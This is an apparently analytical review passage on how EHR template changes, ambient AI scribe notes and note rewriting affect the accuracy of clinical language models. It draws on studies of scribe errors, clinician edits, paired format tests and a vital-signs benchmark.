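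When one institution switched its EHR from GE Centricity to Epic, the same information took a different form in its notes. A Centricity template produced a sentence saying, in effect, that the patient could manage a list of tasks alone. The Epic notes contained questions with short answers, such as "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No", and entries such as "Dressing: Independent".

The researchers ran a rule-based extraction system on these forms of text. Template text written as ordinary sentences caused little trouble, but the questionnaires caused errors because the system processed one sentence at a time and so separated each question from its answer. It might find "difficulty dressing" and miss the "No" that followed. Physical therapy templates caused similar problems because they listed goals and statuses mostly as fragments.

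A language model that processes the whole note at once should be able to connect the question with the answer, unless other software has already split the note into short passages. So a stress test needs to include all the software that handles the note.

Fu and colleagues also found contradictions that no model could resolve from the text alone. In some notes, the questionnaire recorded difficulty with dressing or bathing, while entries elsewhere described the patient as independent in both. The researchers suspect that patients' own questionnaire answers introduced these conflicts. A new template that adds a questionnaire can therefore create contradictions that the old notes didn't have, and the hospital has to decide which entry the model should use.

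Fu and colleagues described how template text affects extraction, but they didn't compare accuracy before and after the move to Epic. None of the other studies described here tested one language model on a hospital's notes before and after a template change either. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of how such a change affects a model. Without it, the likely size of the effect has to be estimated from experiments and from cases where models were moved between hospitals.

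### When the right answers change as well

A new template sometimes arrives together with new categories or definitions. Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2026), in *Clinical-ShiftEval*, simulate two such changes using real referral texts from the Chilean Waiting List Corpus:

- Label-set incompatibility means that the set of possible answers changes over time. They tested this on the task of assigning referrals to medical specialties.
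- Task definition evolution means that the clinical meaning of a label, or the rule for assigning it, changes. They tested this on the task of deciding which diseases have priority.

In both cases the notes can keep the same form while the right answers change, which is a change in P(y | x) in the earlier notation. If a hospital splits "surgery" into "general surgery" and "vascular surgery", a referral for varicose veins may be worded exactly as before, but "surgery" is no longer an acceptable answer.

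Villena and colleagues compared conventional supervised models with in-context learning, which means prompting a large language model. They also tried a hybrid approach.

| Approach | Fall in F1 when the set of answers changed | Fall in F1 when the definition changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | up to 82% | up to 43% |
| In-context learning | 35% | 10% |
| Hybrid | about 8% | about 8% |

The 82% figure doesn't predict the effect of a change of template. A supervised classifier can't return a category added after its training, so it will get every case in that category wrong, but a language model can choose the new category if somebody adds it to the prompt. The comparison therefore favours prompting more than a test of layout alone would.

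This evidence supports one part of the argument by Kellogg and colleagues, that expectations formed on older supervised models don't carry over directly to general language models. It doesn't show that general models are immune to changes in records, since a 35% fall would be serious in any hospital.

As Villena and colleagues retrained the supervised models on more labelled data from the second period, the models gradually recovered, but they overtook the other approaches only once training included at least 30% of that period's data. This suggests that a hospital that changes its categories could use a prompted or hybrid model while clinicians label enough new cases, then check whether a retrained model does better.

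### Stored records and live records

Even if nobody changes the template, a model in daily use can receive data that differs from its test data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this difference at University of Michigan Health, using a logistic regression model that predicted which inpatients would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The model used structured data such as medications, laboratory results and the patient's location in the hospital.

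The researchers developed the model with records from a research data warehouse, where records arrived between a day and a week after staff entered them. For daily use, the model needed a faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours. So when they compared its results on stored records from 2019–20 with its live results from 2020–21, both the year and the data feed had changed.

To separate the two, they waited until the live year was over and extracted the same patients' records again from the warehouse. That gave three AUROCs:

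- stored records, 2019–20: 0.778
- stored records, 2020–21: 0.783
- live records, 2020–21: 0.767

The total loss then splits into a part due to time and a part due to the feed:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

On these estimates, the model ranked patients slightly better in the new year, but the live feed more than cancelled the gain. The differences are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the total loss (−0.033 to 0.056) includes zero. The study is more useful for its method than as proof that live feeds do harm.

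The accuracy of the risk estimates, by contrast, declined mostly with time. Ötles and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for an infection and 0 for none. Lower is better. The score rose from 0.163 on the earlier stored records to 0.186 on the later stored ones and 0.189 on the live ones. The model was worse at estimating patients' risk than at ranking them. Giving every patient a risk of 0.7%, roughly the actual infection rate, would have scored about 0.007, far better than the model did on any of the three sets of records.

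The live system failed to run on 10 days, and most of the patients whose live and stored risk scores differed greatly had been in hospital during those failures. The live feed's medication history also differed from the warehouse version. Using the warehouse version instead raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the live year.

Notes could create a similar gap. A test set from a warehouse may contain final, signed notes, while a live model might receive a draft before the doctor has corrected it. The draft might also lack a section that the doctor adds later, or the live feed might strip out line breaks. A hospital can check for this by saving exactly what the live model received and running the same model on the warehouse copy of those notes. If the outputs differ, the feed or the timing is responsible, because the patients and the model are the same.

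### Why before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret

Ötles and colleagues could separate the effect of time from the effect of the data feed because the same patients' records existed in both forms. Most changes to notes don't leave a second copy to compare. When the VA's pneumonia software moved to Utah, both the EHR and the patients changed. In the group from which the researchers drew their notes, men accounted for 94.6% of VA hospital stays, compared with 53.2% in Utah. Doctors at the two sites also had different writing habits.

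F1 can fall when a condition becomes less common, even if the model handles each note as well as before. Suppose a model finds 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. If half the patients have pneumonia, its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.90. If only a fifth have it, precision falls to about 69% and F1 to 0.78. A hospital that launched a template in spring, as the pneumonia season ended, could easily blame the template for the drop in F1.

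This explanation doesn't fit Utah's discharge summaries, because pneumonia was almost as common in the annotated notes there (45.4%) as in the VA's (48.0%). The error review explains the mistakes better. Unlike a single score, reading the mistakes one by one can show whether a model missed a heading or misunderstood a history, though it takes time.

The reference labels can change too. In Chapman and colleagues' study, two clinicians labelled each VA test note, while one clinician labelled the Utah test notes. Clinicians had agreed closely on other Utah notes, so this probably made little difference. The risk is greater when software supplies the labels. *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers* tests models in both directions between discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, using labels from an automatic rule-based system, which makes it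 possible to test hundreds of thousands of examples. But if the rules work less well on one set of notes, the worse labels can make a model appear to lose accuracy there.

The effects of these changes can also cancel out. A new template might cause errors just as the hospital starts seeing simpler cases, leaving overall accuracy the same. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the new format.

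A staggered launch can help separate a new template's effect from other changes over the same period. For example, a model's accuracy might fall from 93% to 87% in the half of a hospital's clinics that adopt the template in March, and from 92% to 90% over the same months in the clinics that keep the old one. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the template accounts for four of the six percentage points lost. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

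That assumption can fail because clinics that volunteer for the new template may differ from the rest, and visits where doctors choose to use an ambient scribe may differ from other visits. A paired test doesn't rely on this assumption, but someone has to create a second version of each note.

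## How ambient scribes have changed the notes themselves

To test a model on ambient notes before adopting an ambient scribe, a hospital has to create notes that resemble what the scribe will produce. Researchers have described real scribe text by comparing notes from before and after a scribe was introduced, comparing drafts with the notes clinicians signed, and checking drafts against the conversation with the patient. A realistic simulation needs all three comparisons because each measures something different.

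### Longer and more predictable histories

In a preprint, Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) analysed 6,026 matched outpatient notes from before and after Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, introduced two ambient scribes, Nuance's DAX and Abridge. They compared each clinician's ambient notes with the same clinician's earlier ones, so differences between clinicians can't explain the results. They focused on the history of present illness, an account of the patient's complaint, and the assessment and plan, the clinician's conclusions and next steps. They also read 50 pairs of notes to check the automated measurements.

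Histories were longer with both scribes, as were their sentences and clauses. Grammatically linked words, such as a subject and its verb, were further apart. Fewer words were ambiguous, and the text was more coherent, both between adjacent sentences and across the section.

The histories also had lower perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N,

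perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after processing the earlier ones. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Typed shorthand such as "Pt c/o CP x2d" would probably have a higher perplexity than "The patient reports chest pain for the past two days".

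Li and colleagues interpret the lower perplexity as a sign that scribes standardise the language of the history. That seems right, though a language model wrote the drafts, so it isn't surprising that other language models can predict them well. Low perplexity also isn't evidence of accuracy, since "lungs clear" is a predictable phrase whether or not anyone listened to the patient's lungs.

The assessment and plan changed less, and in mixed directions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the section's more structured, templated form. The effects also varied with the vendor and with the clinician's role and specialty. A simulation that lengthened every section by the same percentage would therefore imitate these notes poorly.

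Ambient scribes don't always lengthen notes. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites one study of emergency visits in which notes were shorter with ambient AI. The emergency setting may explain the shorter notes, or the scribe may have left things out. A hospital therefore needs to measure the length of each section in its own pilot notes.

### What clinicians change before signing

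The University of California, Irvine keeps both the scribe's draft and the final note. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections from visits that used Abridge. They used a dictionary to count lay terms, such as "high blood pressure", and clinical terms, such as "hypertension".

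Clinicians mostly shortened the drafts rather than replacing lay terms with clinical ones. Between draft and final note, the number of lay terms fell by 28.1% and the number of clinical terms by 29.1%. The drafts had about 85 lay terms for every 100 clinical terms, and the final notes had about 86, so the mix hardly changed. Clinicians directly substituted a clinical term for its lay equivalent in only 5.8% of sections. The paper's abstract describes a consistent shift towards clinical terminology, but these totals fit better with its discussion, which describes clinicians as acting mainly as "compressors and organizers".

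The amount of editing varied by section. The table gives the average number of terms per section.

| Section | Lay terms deleted | Lay terms added | Clinical terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 18.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 13.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Results | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Physical exam | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The amount of editing varied even more by clinician. Of the 207 clinicians with enough sections to classify, 28 rewrote their drafts heavily and four accepted every draft with its terminology unchanged. The other 175 fell in between. Two clinicians using the same scribe can therefore give a clinical language model quite different notes.

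Clinicians also adjust how certain a draft sounds. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 pairs of sections from two vendors for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe". Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. They added hedging in 4,803 sections where the replaced text had none, and removed all of it in 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

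This is weaker evidence of growing caution than it first appears. The number of hedges in the replaced text rose by 49%, but the text itself grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, so the number of hedges per word barely changed. The list of terms counted as hedges also includes "or" and "if", which often don't express diagnostic doubt. Zhou and colleagues also left deleted sentences out of their main comparison, so the results don't show whether the whole note became more tentative.

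Word counts can't show whether an edit changed a fact. For that, eight coders read 713 edits in 200 notes for Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, using two vendors' scribes. Most of the edits concerned clinical content:

| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
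| Procedures, tests and laboratory orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context | 17.8% |
| Lay terms or jargon | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Certainty | 4.1% |

An edit could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so small differences between categories mean little. Because the sample included only edited notes, the percentages don't measure how often clinicians correct a draft.

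Clinicians restored or added details that made statements usable. One changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gave an actual dose of the epilepsy drug. A hand surgeon added measurements for individual fingers, and other clinicians added the timing of symptoms or changed "due to" to "likely due to". They removed duplicated text, patients' theories about what had caused their symptoms, and passages on medications that were irrelevant to the specialty. They also turned long paragraphs into lists and moved surgical or social history into its own section.

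Guo and colleagues didn't have the recordings, so they couldn't tell whether an edit corrected the scribe's mistake or added something nobody had said. The finger measurements could be either. This matters for a simulation because a note generated from a transcript will lack whatever the clinician would have added from memory or the chart.

### Errors and omissions in the drafts

Checking a draft against the conversation shows what the scribe got wrong. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. They used 57 recorded British primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 US outpatient visits from a public benchmark, and 40 scenarios they had written. One language model searched each note for errors in twelve separate passes. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important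 candidate errors, and a third settled disagreements.

The panel confirmed 618 findings, though some described the same error, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct ones. At least one confirmed failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes, and 15.4% had an omission. The findings divide as follows:

- Wrong information (33.5%): one draft recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG) as done when the clinic still had to arrange it.
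- Additions (29.3%): two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.
- Omissions (23.1%): some notes left out an allergy status that the patient had given.
- Misplaced or irrelevant text (7.4%).

The remaining 6.6% didn't fit the categories. The scribes had no access to a patient record and invented names, sexes and dates, which would be less common in a hospital. Without these errors, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

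The headline rate depends heavily on the standard for counting an error. Fox and colleagues had a fifth of the notes reviewed again under other standards. The strict panel flagged 27.8% of these notes, and one of its two models working alone flagged 54.8%. The other model flagged 96.5% when told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. The strict panel's rate therefore probably underestimates how many notes contain something a clinician would want to fix.

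Omissions are especially hard to count. The panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, partly because it counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. That rule suits a model that receives the whole note, but if other software passes it only the medication section, a dose recorded elsewhere is effectively missing. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI drafts reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. That is close to Fox and colleagues' 15.4%, but the two groups used such different methods that the agreement could be a coincidence.

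These rates don't show whether scribes make more mistakes than people do, but a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* included human note-takers. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), researchers gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what wrote them. NEJM Clinician adds that each visit had three human notes and six raters scored each note. Some recordings had accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks.

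EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that clinicians' notes scored higher on average than AI scribes' notes in all five cases. The gap was widest in one case where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. The scores were 42.2 and 34.8 in a chest pain case, and 38.4 and 32.8 in a heart failure case. The differences in the other two cases weren't statistically significant. The scribes did worst on thoroughness, organization and usefulness. These scores measure quality and can't be converted into an error or omission rate.

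A smaller outpatient trial found the reverse. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organization, where scribes did badly in the *Annals* study. The results may differ because clinicians in the trial wrote their notes during ordinary work, while those in the *Annals* study worked from recordings. The scoring method is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of 0.07.

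Suki, a company that sells a scribe, also compared ambient notes with human ones. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues found hallucinations (statements without support in the visit) in 31% of the ambient notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. The gap is more informative than either figure, because a reviewer who finds hallucinations in a fifth of doctors' own notes is probably applying a strict standard to both. The errors in the physicians' notes also mean that a stress test can't treat the old notes as an error-free baseline.

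### Models that process scribe notes

The most important effect of scribes on clinical language models is their effect on accuracy, but no published study appears to have compared a model's accuracy on scribe-written and clinician-written notes from the same visits. Togunwa and Platt pointed to this gap in their commentary.

The nearest evidence concerns AI-written chart summaries rather than ambient scribe notes. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted these summaries into patients' notes and had other models summarise the hospital stay. For comparison, it inserted the same amount of copied human text in the same places, and also tested an AI-reworded version of that text.

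Rewording alone changed the ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary, by at most 0.07 percentage points. Inserting increasing amounts of AI-written summaries lowered the score by 0.28, 0.59 and 0.92 points compared with the reworded text. These losses are small, and a lower ROUGE-L score can reflect only different wording. But when the researchers inserted the most AI-written text, a model acting as judge also rated the summaries generated from those notes 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale than summaries generated from notes with copied human text.

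If the same holds for scribes, missing and invented facts will do more harm than long sentences. It may not hold, since a chart summary isn't a record of a conversation, and an older, locally trained classifier could be more sensitive to wording than these models were. The *Annals* recordings would allow a direct test, because each visit has notes from both scribes and people. Five visits are too few to estimate accuracy, but they could show whether a larger study is worth running.

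### What a simulated ambient note should match

A hospital can use these findings to choose what to measure in its real pilot notes and then in its simulated ones. If it has no pilot yet, it can start from the published results, but it shouldn't assume they apply everywhere.

| Difference | What to measure | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words in each section | Longer histories, less change in the assessment and plan (Mass General Brigham) |
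| Sentence style | Sentence length, and perplexity under one fixed model | Longer sentences and lower perplexity in histories |
| Terms | Lay and clinical terms per 100 words | Editing cuts both by over a quarter but barely changes the mix |
| Hedges | Hedges per 100 words, leaving out "or" and "if" | Editing adds hedges roughly in line with added words |
| Layout | Headings, lists and the section that holds each key fact | Clinicians break up paragraphs and move history to other sections |
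| Omissions | Share of notes that lack an important fact from the visit | 15.4% of drafts under a strict standard |
| Unsupported statements | Share of notes with invented examinations, allergies or completed tests | Additions make up 29.3% of confirmed findings |
| Details from outside the conversation | Facts that clinicians add to the draft | Doses and specialty measurements |

The first four rows concern style and the last three concern content, while layout can involve both. Only the content changes can alter the right answer, so the two are worth simulating separately. The hospital can first restyle a note with every fact intact, then make a second copy with realistic omissions and unsupported statements. If it makes only the second copy and the model's answers get worse, it won't know whether the style caused the decline or the model correctly reported the contents of a faulty note.

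The second copy also needs its own reference answers, because the ECG error makes "ECG performed" correct according to the note but false for the patient.

The hospital should take all these measurements separately for each vendor. In Fox and colleagues' census, a group of 53 findings about missing diagnoses came entirely from one scribe, while the findings about invented calendar dates came from the other two. A simulated note with an average amount of each problem wouldn't resemble notes from any of the three products. Because drafting models change, the hospital should also record the date of the notes and, if the vendor discloses it, the software version.

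Finally, the simulated notes must be at the same stage of editing as the notes the clinical language model will receive. Fox and colleagues counted errors in unedited drafts, and clinicians correct some of those before signing. If the model runs on signed notes, a simulation built from raw drafts will probably contain too many errors and too much text. The hospital can reduce this problem by having a few clinicians, including some who usually change very little, edit a sample of simulated drafts as they would in clinic.

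## Experiments that rewrite notes into new templates

When a hospital runs a paired test of a new template, the main risk is that rewriting the notes changes a fact, which would make the test count a correct answer as an error.

### The paired test step by step

1. Choose notes with reference answers. Some of them should lack the fact in question, because a model can also fail by inventing an answer.
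2. Convert each note to the new layout and keep the original.
3. Check that the facts survived. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should fix or discard the faulty conversions, since it is tempting to discard pairs that make the model look bad.
4. Run the frozen model on both versions. "Frozen" means that the model version, the prompt, the settings and any software that prepares the note stay the same. Running the original notes twice shows how often answers change by chance.
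5. Compare both answers with the reference answer, pair by pair.

Suppose a hospital tests 500 pairs and gets these results:

| | Right on new version | Wrong on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on old version | 450 | 24 |
| Wrong on old version | 9 | 17 |

Accuracy falls from 94.8% to 91.8%, a loss of three percentage points ((24 − 9) / 500). A statistical test can show whether chance could explain the gap. Staff can also read the 24 notes on which the model newly failed. This may reveal a cause, such as a missed heading, as the error review did for the pneumonia software in Utah.

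### Three ways to convert a note

The simplest method uses rules to make the same edits to every note, such as changing "Physical exam" to "Objective" or moving the medication list to the end. A faulty rule is easy to find because it repeats its mistake in many notes. But rules can't match each sentence to the medical problem it belongs to, and even simple substitutions can change a note's meaning. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, replaced words with supposed synonyms from a list. In one example, "able to tolerate procedure" became "able to tolerate therapy".

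Rendering starts from structured data instead of an existing note. Software inserts stored values, such as a heart rate of 76, into the fields or sentences of each layout. It can calculate the reference answers from the same values, so clinicians don't have to label anything. But the text contains only what was in the database, so rendering works better for testing a template that imports vital signs than one that changes how doctors explain a diagnosis.

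In *SimSUM*, Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester (2024) simulated records for 10,000 primary care patients. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a note from each patient's symptoms and underlying conditions, then rewrite it in a compact style with abbreviations and clipped sentences. Five general practitioners reviewed 30 of the notes and found the content realistic, but several said their own notes were less tidy.

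A language model can also convert existing notes, including free text that a set of rules could not handle. Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 reorganise 1,618 typed notes from a neurology clinic under seven fixed headings. They estimated that converting each note took about 20 seconds and cost 1 to 10 cents.

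The instructions given to GPT-4 would need changing for a stress test, because it did more than rearrange the notes. It expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note, corrected spelling and grammar, and replaced informal terms with standard ones. That was the purpose of the project, but a real template change wouldn't clean up the doctors' writing. If the converter expands "MS" to "multiple sclerosis", the clinical language model no longer has to interpret the abbreviation, which makes the new version easier. If the converter picks the wrong meaning, it changes the content. For a template test, the prompt should specify the new layout and tell the converter not to change the wording.

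A template's layout can also cause facts to be lost. The template Hier and colleagues gave GPT-4 has fields for blood pressure, pulse, temperature and weight, but none for oxygen saturation. They told GPT-4 to keep all the data, but it had to choose where to put any measurement without a field.

### One note in three layouts

Here is an invented note written as a narrative:

> Mr B, 64, has had a dry cough for three weeks. It began a few days after he started lisinopril for high blood pressure. No fever. His wife thinks he may have lost weight. He stopped smoking in 2015. BP 142/84. Stop lisinopril, start losartan 50 mg daily.

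A problem list groups the same visit by diagnosis or complaint:

> 1. Cough: dry, three weeks, no fever. Possible weight loss.
> 2. Hypertension: BP 142/84. Stop lisinopril, start losartan 50 mg daily.
> 3. Former smoker, stopped 2015.

The third layout uses checkboxes, and every symptom is set to "No" unless the clinician changes it:

> Cough: Yes. Fever: No. Coughing up blood: No. Weight loss: No. Current smoker: No. BP: 142/84. Medication: losartan 50 mg daily.

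The correct answers to some questions depend on the layout:

| Question about what the note records | Narrative | Problem list | Checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was his blood pressure? | 142/84 | 142/84 | 142/84 |
| Does he have a fever? | No | No | No |
| Did the cough follow a new drug? | Yes, lisinopril | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Has he ever smoked? | Yes, until 2015 | Yes, until 2015 | Not recorded |
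| Has he lost weight? | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Has he coughed up blood? | Not recorded | Not recorded | No |

For blood pressure and fever, only the format changes. The problem list also changes the content when it separates the cough from the drug that preceded it. A doctor or a language model might still suspect the connection, because lisinopril often causes a dry cough. The hospital then has to decide whether to accept an inferred answer or only one stated in the note.

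The checkboxes do more damage. They omit the smoking history, contradict the wife's concern about weight loss, and add a statement nobody made about coughing up blood. If the hospital uses a model to flag patients who may need a chest X-ray, the checkbox version gives it much less evidence for flagging Mr B.

Converting the narrative note to checkboxes changes the correct answers to four of the six questions, regardless of the model. A format test can therefore use only the other two, about blood pressure and fever. The four questions whose answers change belong in a separate content test, and may also be a good reason to fix the template.

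### What bad conversions cost

Suppose a hospital converts 1,000 notes and the converter alters the deciding fact in 20 of them. The model was right on 95% of the original notes, so it was probably right on about 19 of those 20. If it now correctly reports the altered facts, its answers no longer match the labels from the original notes. This adds about 19 errors and lowers measured accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points, even though the model handled both layouts equally well.

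If c is the share of conversions that alter the deciding fact, then

true loss ≥ measured loss − c

With c at 2%, a measured loss of three points could reflect a true loss of only one. If the hospital's pass margin is two points, conversion errors alone could produce a measured loss almost that large. Bad conversions can also hide a loss, for example when the converter expands an abbreviation that the model would have misunderstood.

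How to check the facts depends on the size of the edit. *DeVisE* changed one value at a time in intensive care notes, so a standard file-comparison tool could confirm that nothing else had changed. It also checked all the notes by hand and corrected about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted from them. File comparison is less useful for a full rewrite because nearly every line differs. Software can instead list the numbers, dates and drug names in both versions and flag any that appear in only one.

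A language model can check the remaining notes, but it may miss errors. Rabaey and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of the 10,000 notes it had written matched the patient's data. It flagged 52, and they confirmed the errors and had it rewrite those notes. That suggests an error rate of about 0.5%, which is probably too low. The five doctors gave the notes an average of 4.69 out of 5 for consistency, and in most of the inconsistencies they found, GPT-4o had broken an instruction, usually by inventing extra symptoms.

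The compact versions may also have lost some negative findings. Among patients without a cough, an automated search found a statement about coughing in 64.5% of the full notes and 59.4% of the compact ones. The search missed more statements in compact notes, which may explain some of the gap. Still, negative findings are an obvious thing to drop when shortening a note, so a fact check should look for them specifically.

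Hier and colleagues compared 20 standardized notes with their originals in detail and found no loss of content, but 20 notes are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. If a share c of conversions is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n notes is (1 − c)ⁿ. For 20 notes, that chance falls to 5% only when c reaches about 14%. A hospital would need about 149 clean conversions to rule out a rate of 2% with the same confidence. For each pair, the reviewer needs to check only the fact that decides the answer, so this is less work than it sounds.

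### Vital signs in three formats

The vital-signs test by Nguyen and colleagues, a benchmark called ClinicNumRobBench released in April 2026, is a detailed example of rendering. The researchers took patients from MIMIC-IV, each with 1 to 50 sets of vital signs, and presented those vital signs as data fields, as fixed sentences and as note-style text.

To make the note-style text, the researchers started with 180,000 patient descriptions from Open Patients and kept about 15,000 that mentioned vital signs and at least five numbers. They used GPT-4.1-mini to locate the vital signs and kept the 2,300 texts in which it found all five they wanted. From each text, they took the passage from the first vital sign to the last and replaced its numbers with those of a MIMIC-IV patient. Open Patients includes exam questions and published case reports, so the phrasing is varied but may not match how a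 hospital's own doctors write. The method may also favour GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 17 models tested, because it excluded any phrasing in which that model couldn't find the vital signs.

The 42 question templates cover four tasks:

- Retrieval (6 templates): what was the heart rate at a given time?
- Arithmetic (10): for example, what was the mean arterial pressure? This is the lower blood pressure plus a third of the gap between the two readings, so 120/80 gives 80 + 40/3, or about 93.
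- Comparison (23): when did oxygen saturation first drop below a threshold, or when was the heart rate highest?
- Aggregation (3): how many records show a mean arterial pressure above 100?

The paper reports 1,624 questions in total, but its figures for the four tasks add up to 1,424. After software removed units and trailing zeros, answers had to match exactly.

The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models, first with data fields and then with note-style text. The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, where the developers have published them.

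| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 98.8 | 97.3 → 93.5 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 78.6 → 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96.3 | 96.7 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 83.0 | 82.6 → 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 99.6 → 96.3 | 96.0 → 92.2 | 93.7 → 79.4 | 73.6 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning (8) | 100 → 87.9 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 94.3 → 77.3 | 76.6 → 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 100 → 92.1 | 79.2 → 73.0 | 63.5 → 40.5 | 41.8 → 30.9 |
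| Llama 3.1 (8) | 95.0 → 88.8 | 60.8 → 66.3 | 18.4 → 25.5 | 15.9 → 20.9 |
| UltraMedical (8) | 89.6 → 66.3 | 66.7 → 42.7 | 27.2 → 18.9 | 31.3 → 15.4 |

Moving the values from data fields into a fixed sentence made little difference to the strongest models. GPT-5's accuracy changed by less than two points on every task. A new template that always words a measurement the same way may therefore do little harm to accuracy.

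The note-style text lowered most scores, by amounts that depended on the task. GPT-5 lost about one point on retrieval and 16 on aggregation. Counting and comparing are harder because the model has to process every record correctly. If it got each record right 98% of the time, it would get all ten records in a series right only about 82% of the time. These results therefore matter less to a hospital that extracts single values from notes than to one that asks a model to count abnormal readings over a long stay.

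Llama 3.1 did better with note-style text on three of the four tasks, though its scores on two of them were very low to begin with. UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on medical data, did worse on all four. Its retrieval accuracy fell by 23 points, while Llama 3.1's fell by six. So further medical training can make a model more sensitive to format.

Some questions may have more than one right answer. With the fixed sentences, GPT-4.1-mini was right every time about when a value first dropped below a threshold, but only 91% of the time about when a value was highest. If the highest heart rate occurred twice, either time would be correct, but exact matching would accept only one. This matters less for comparing the formats, because all three use the same questions.

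### What explains the loss on note-style text

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the fixed sentence one feature at a time and measured accuracy on aggregation. The last row of the table gives the result with full note-style text.

| Version | Gemma 3 (4) | Qwen2.5 (7) | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3 with reasoning (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 43.8 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Abbreviated names | 33.3 | 50.3 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
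| No units | 39.8 | 55.7 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| Abbreviated names and no units | 30.8 | 50.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Different order | 43.7 | 55.7 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| Different separators | 39.3 | 55.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| Note-style text | 30.9 | 49.3 | 71.6 | 63.2 |

They conclude that abbreviations and missing units are the main causes of error. That fits the smaller models. Gemma 3 lost 13 points when both changes were made, as much as it lost on note-style text. But the two changes account for only three of the ten points GPT-4.1-mini lost on note-style text and two of the 19 Qwen3 lost, so something else must explain most of the loss in the stronger models. GPT-5 wasn't part of this comparison.

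One possible explanation is that the note-style text was longer. Another is that each patient's records mixed several styles, which wouldn't happen with a hospital's own template. Conversion errors may also have contributed. The researchers checked 100 random outputs by hand and found 96% correct, but it isn't clear whether an output was a single record or a patient's whole series.

If the unit checked was a single record, errors accumulate across a series. Suppose 4% of records have one wrong value, spread evenly over the five vital signs. A given vital sign is then wrong in 0.8% of records, and about 8% of ten-record series contain at least one wrong value for it. Many of these errors wouldn't change the answer, because a heart rate of 72 instead of 76 is still normal. Conversion errors could still account for a noticeable part of a ten-point loss on aggregation, but for very little of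 a loss on retrieval, where a question depends on one value.

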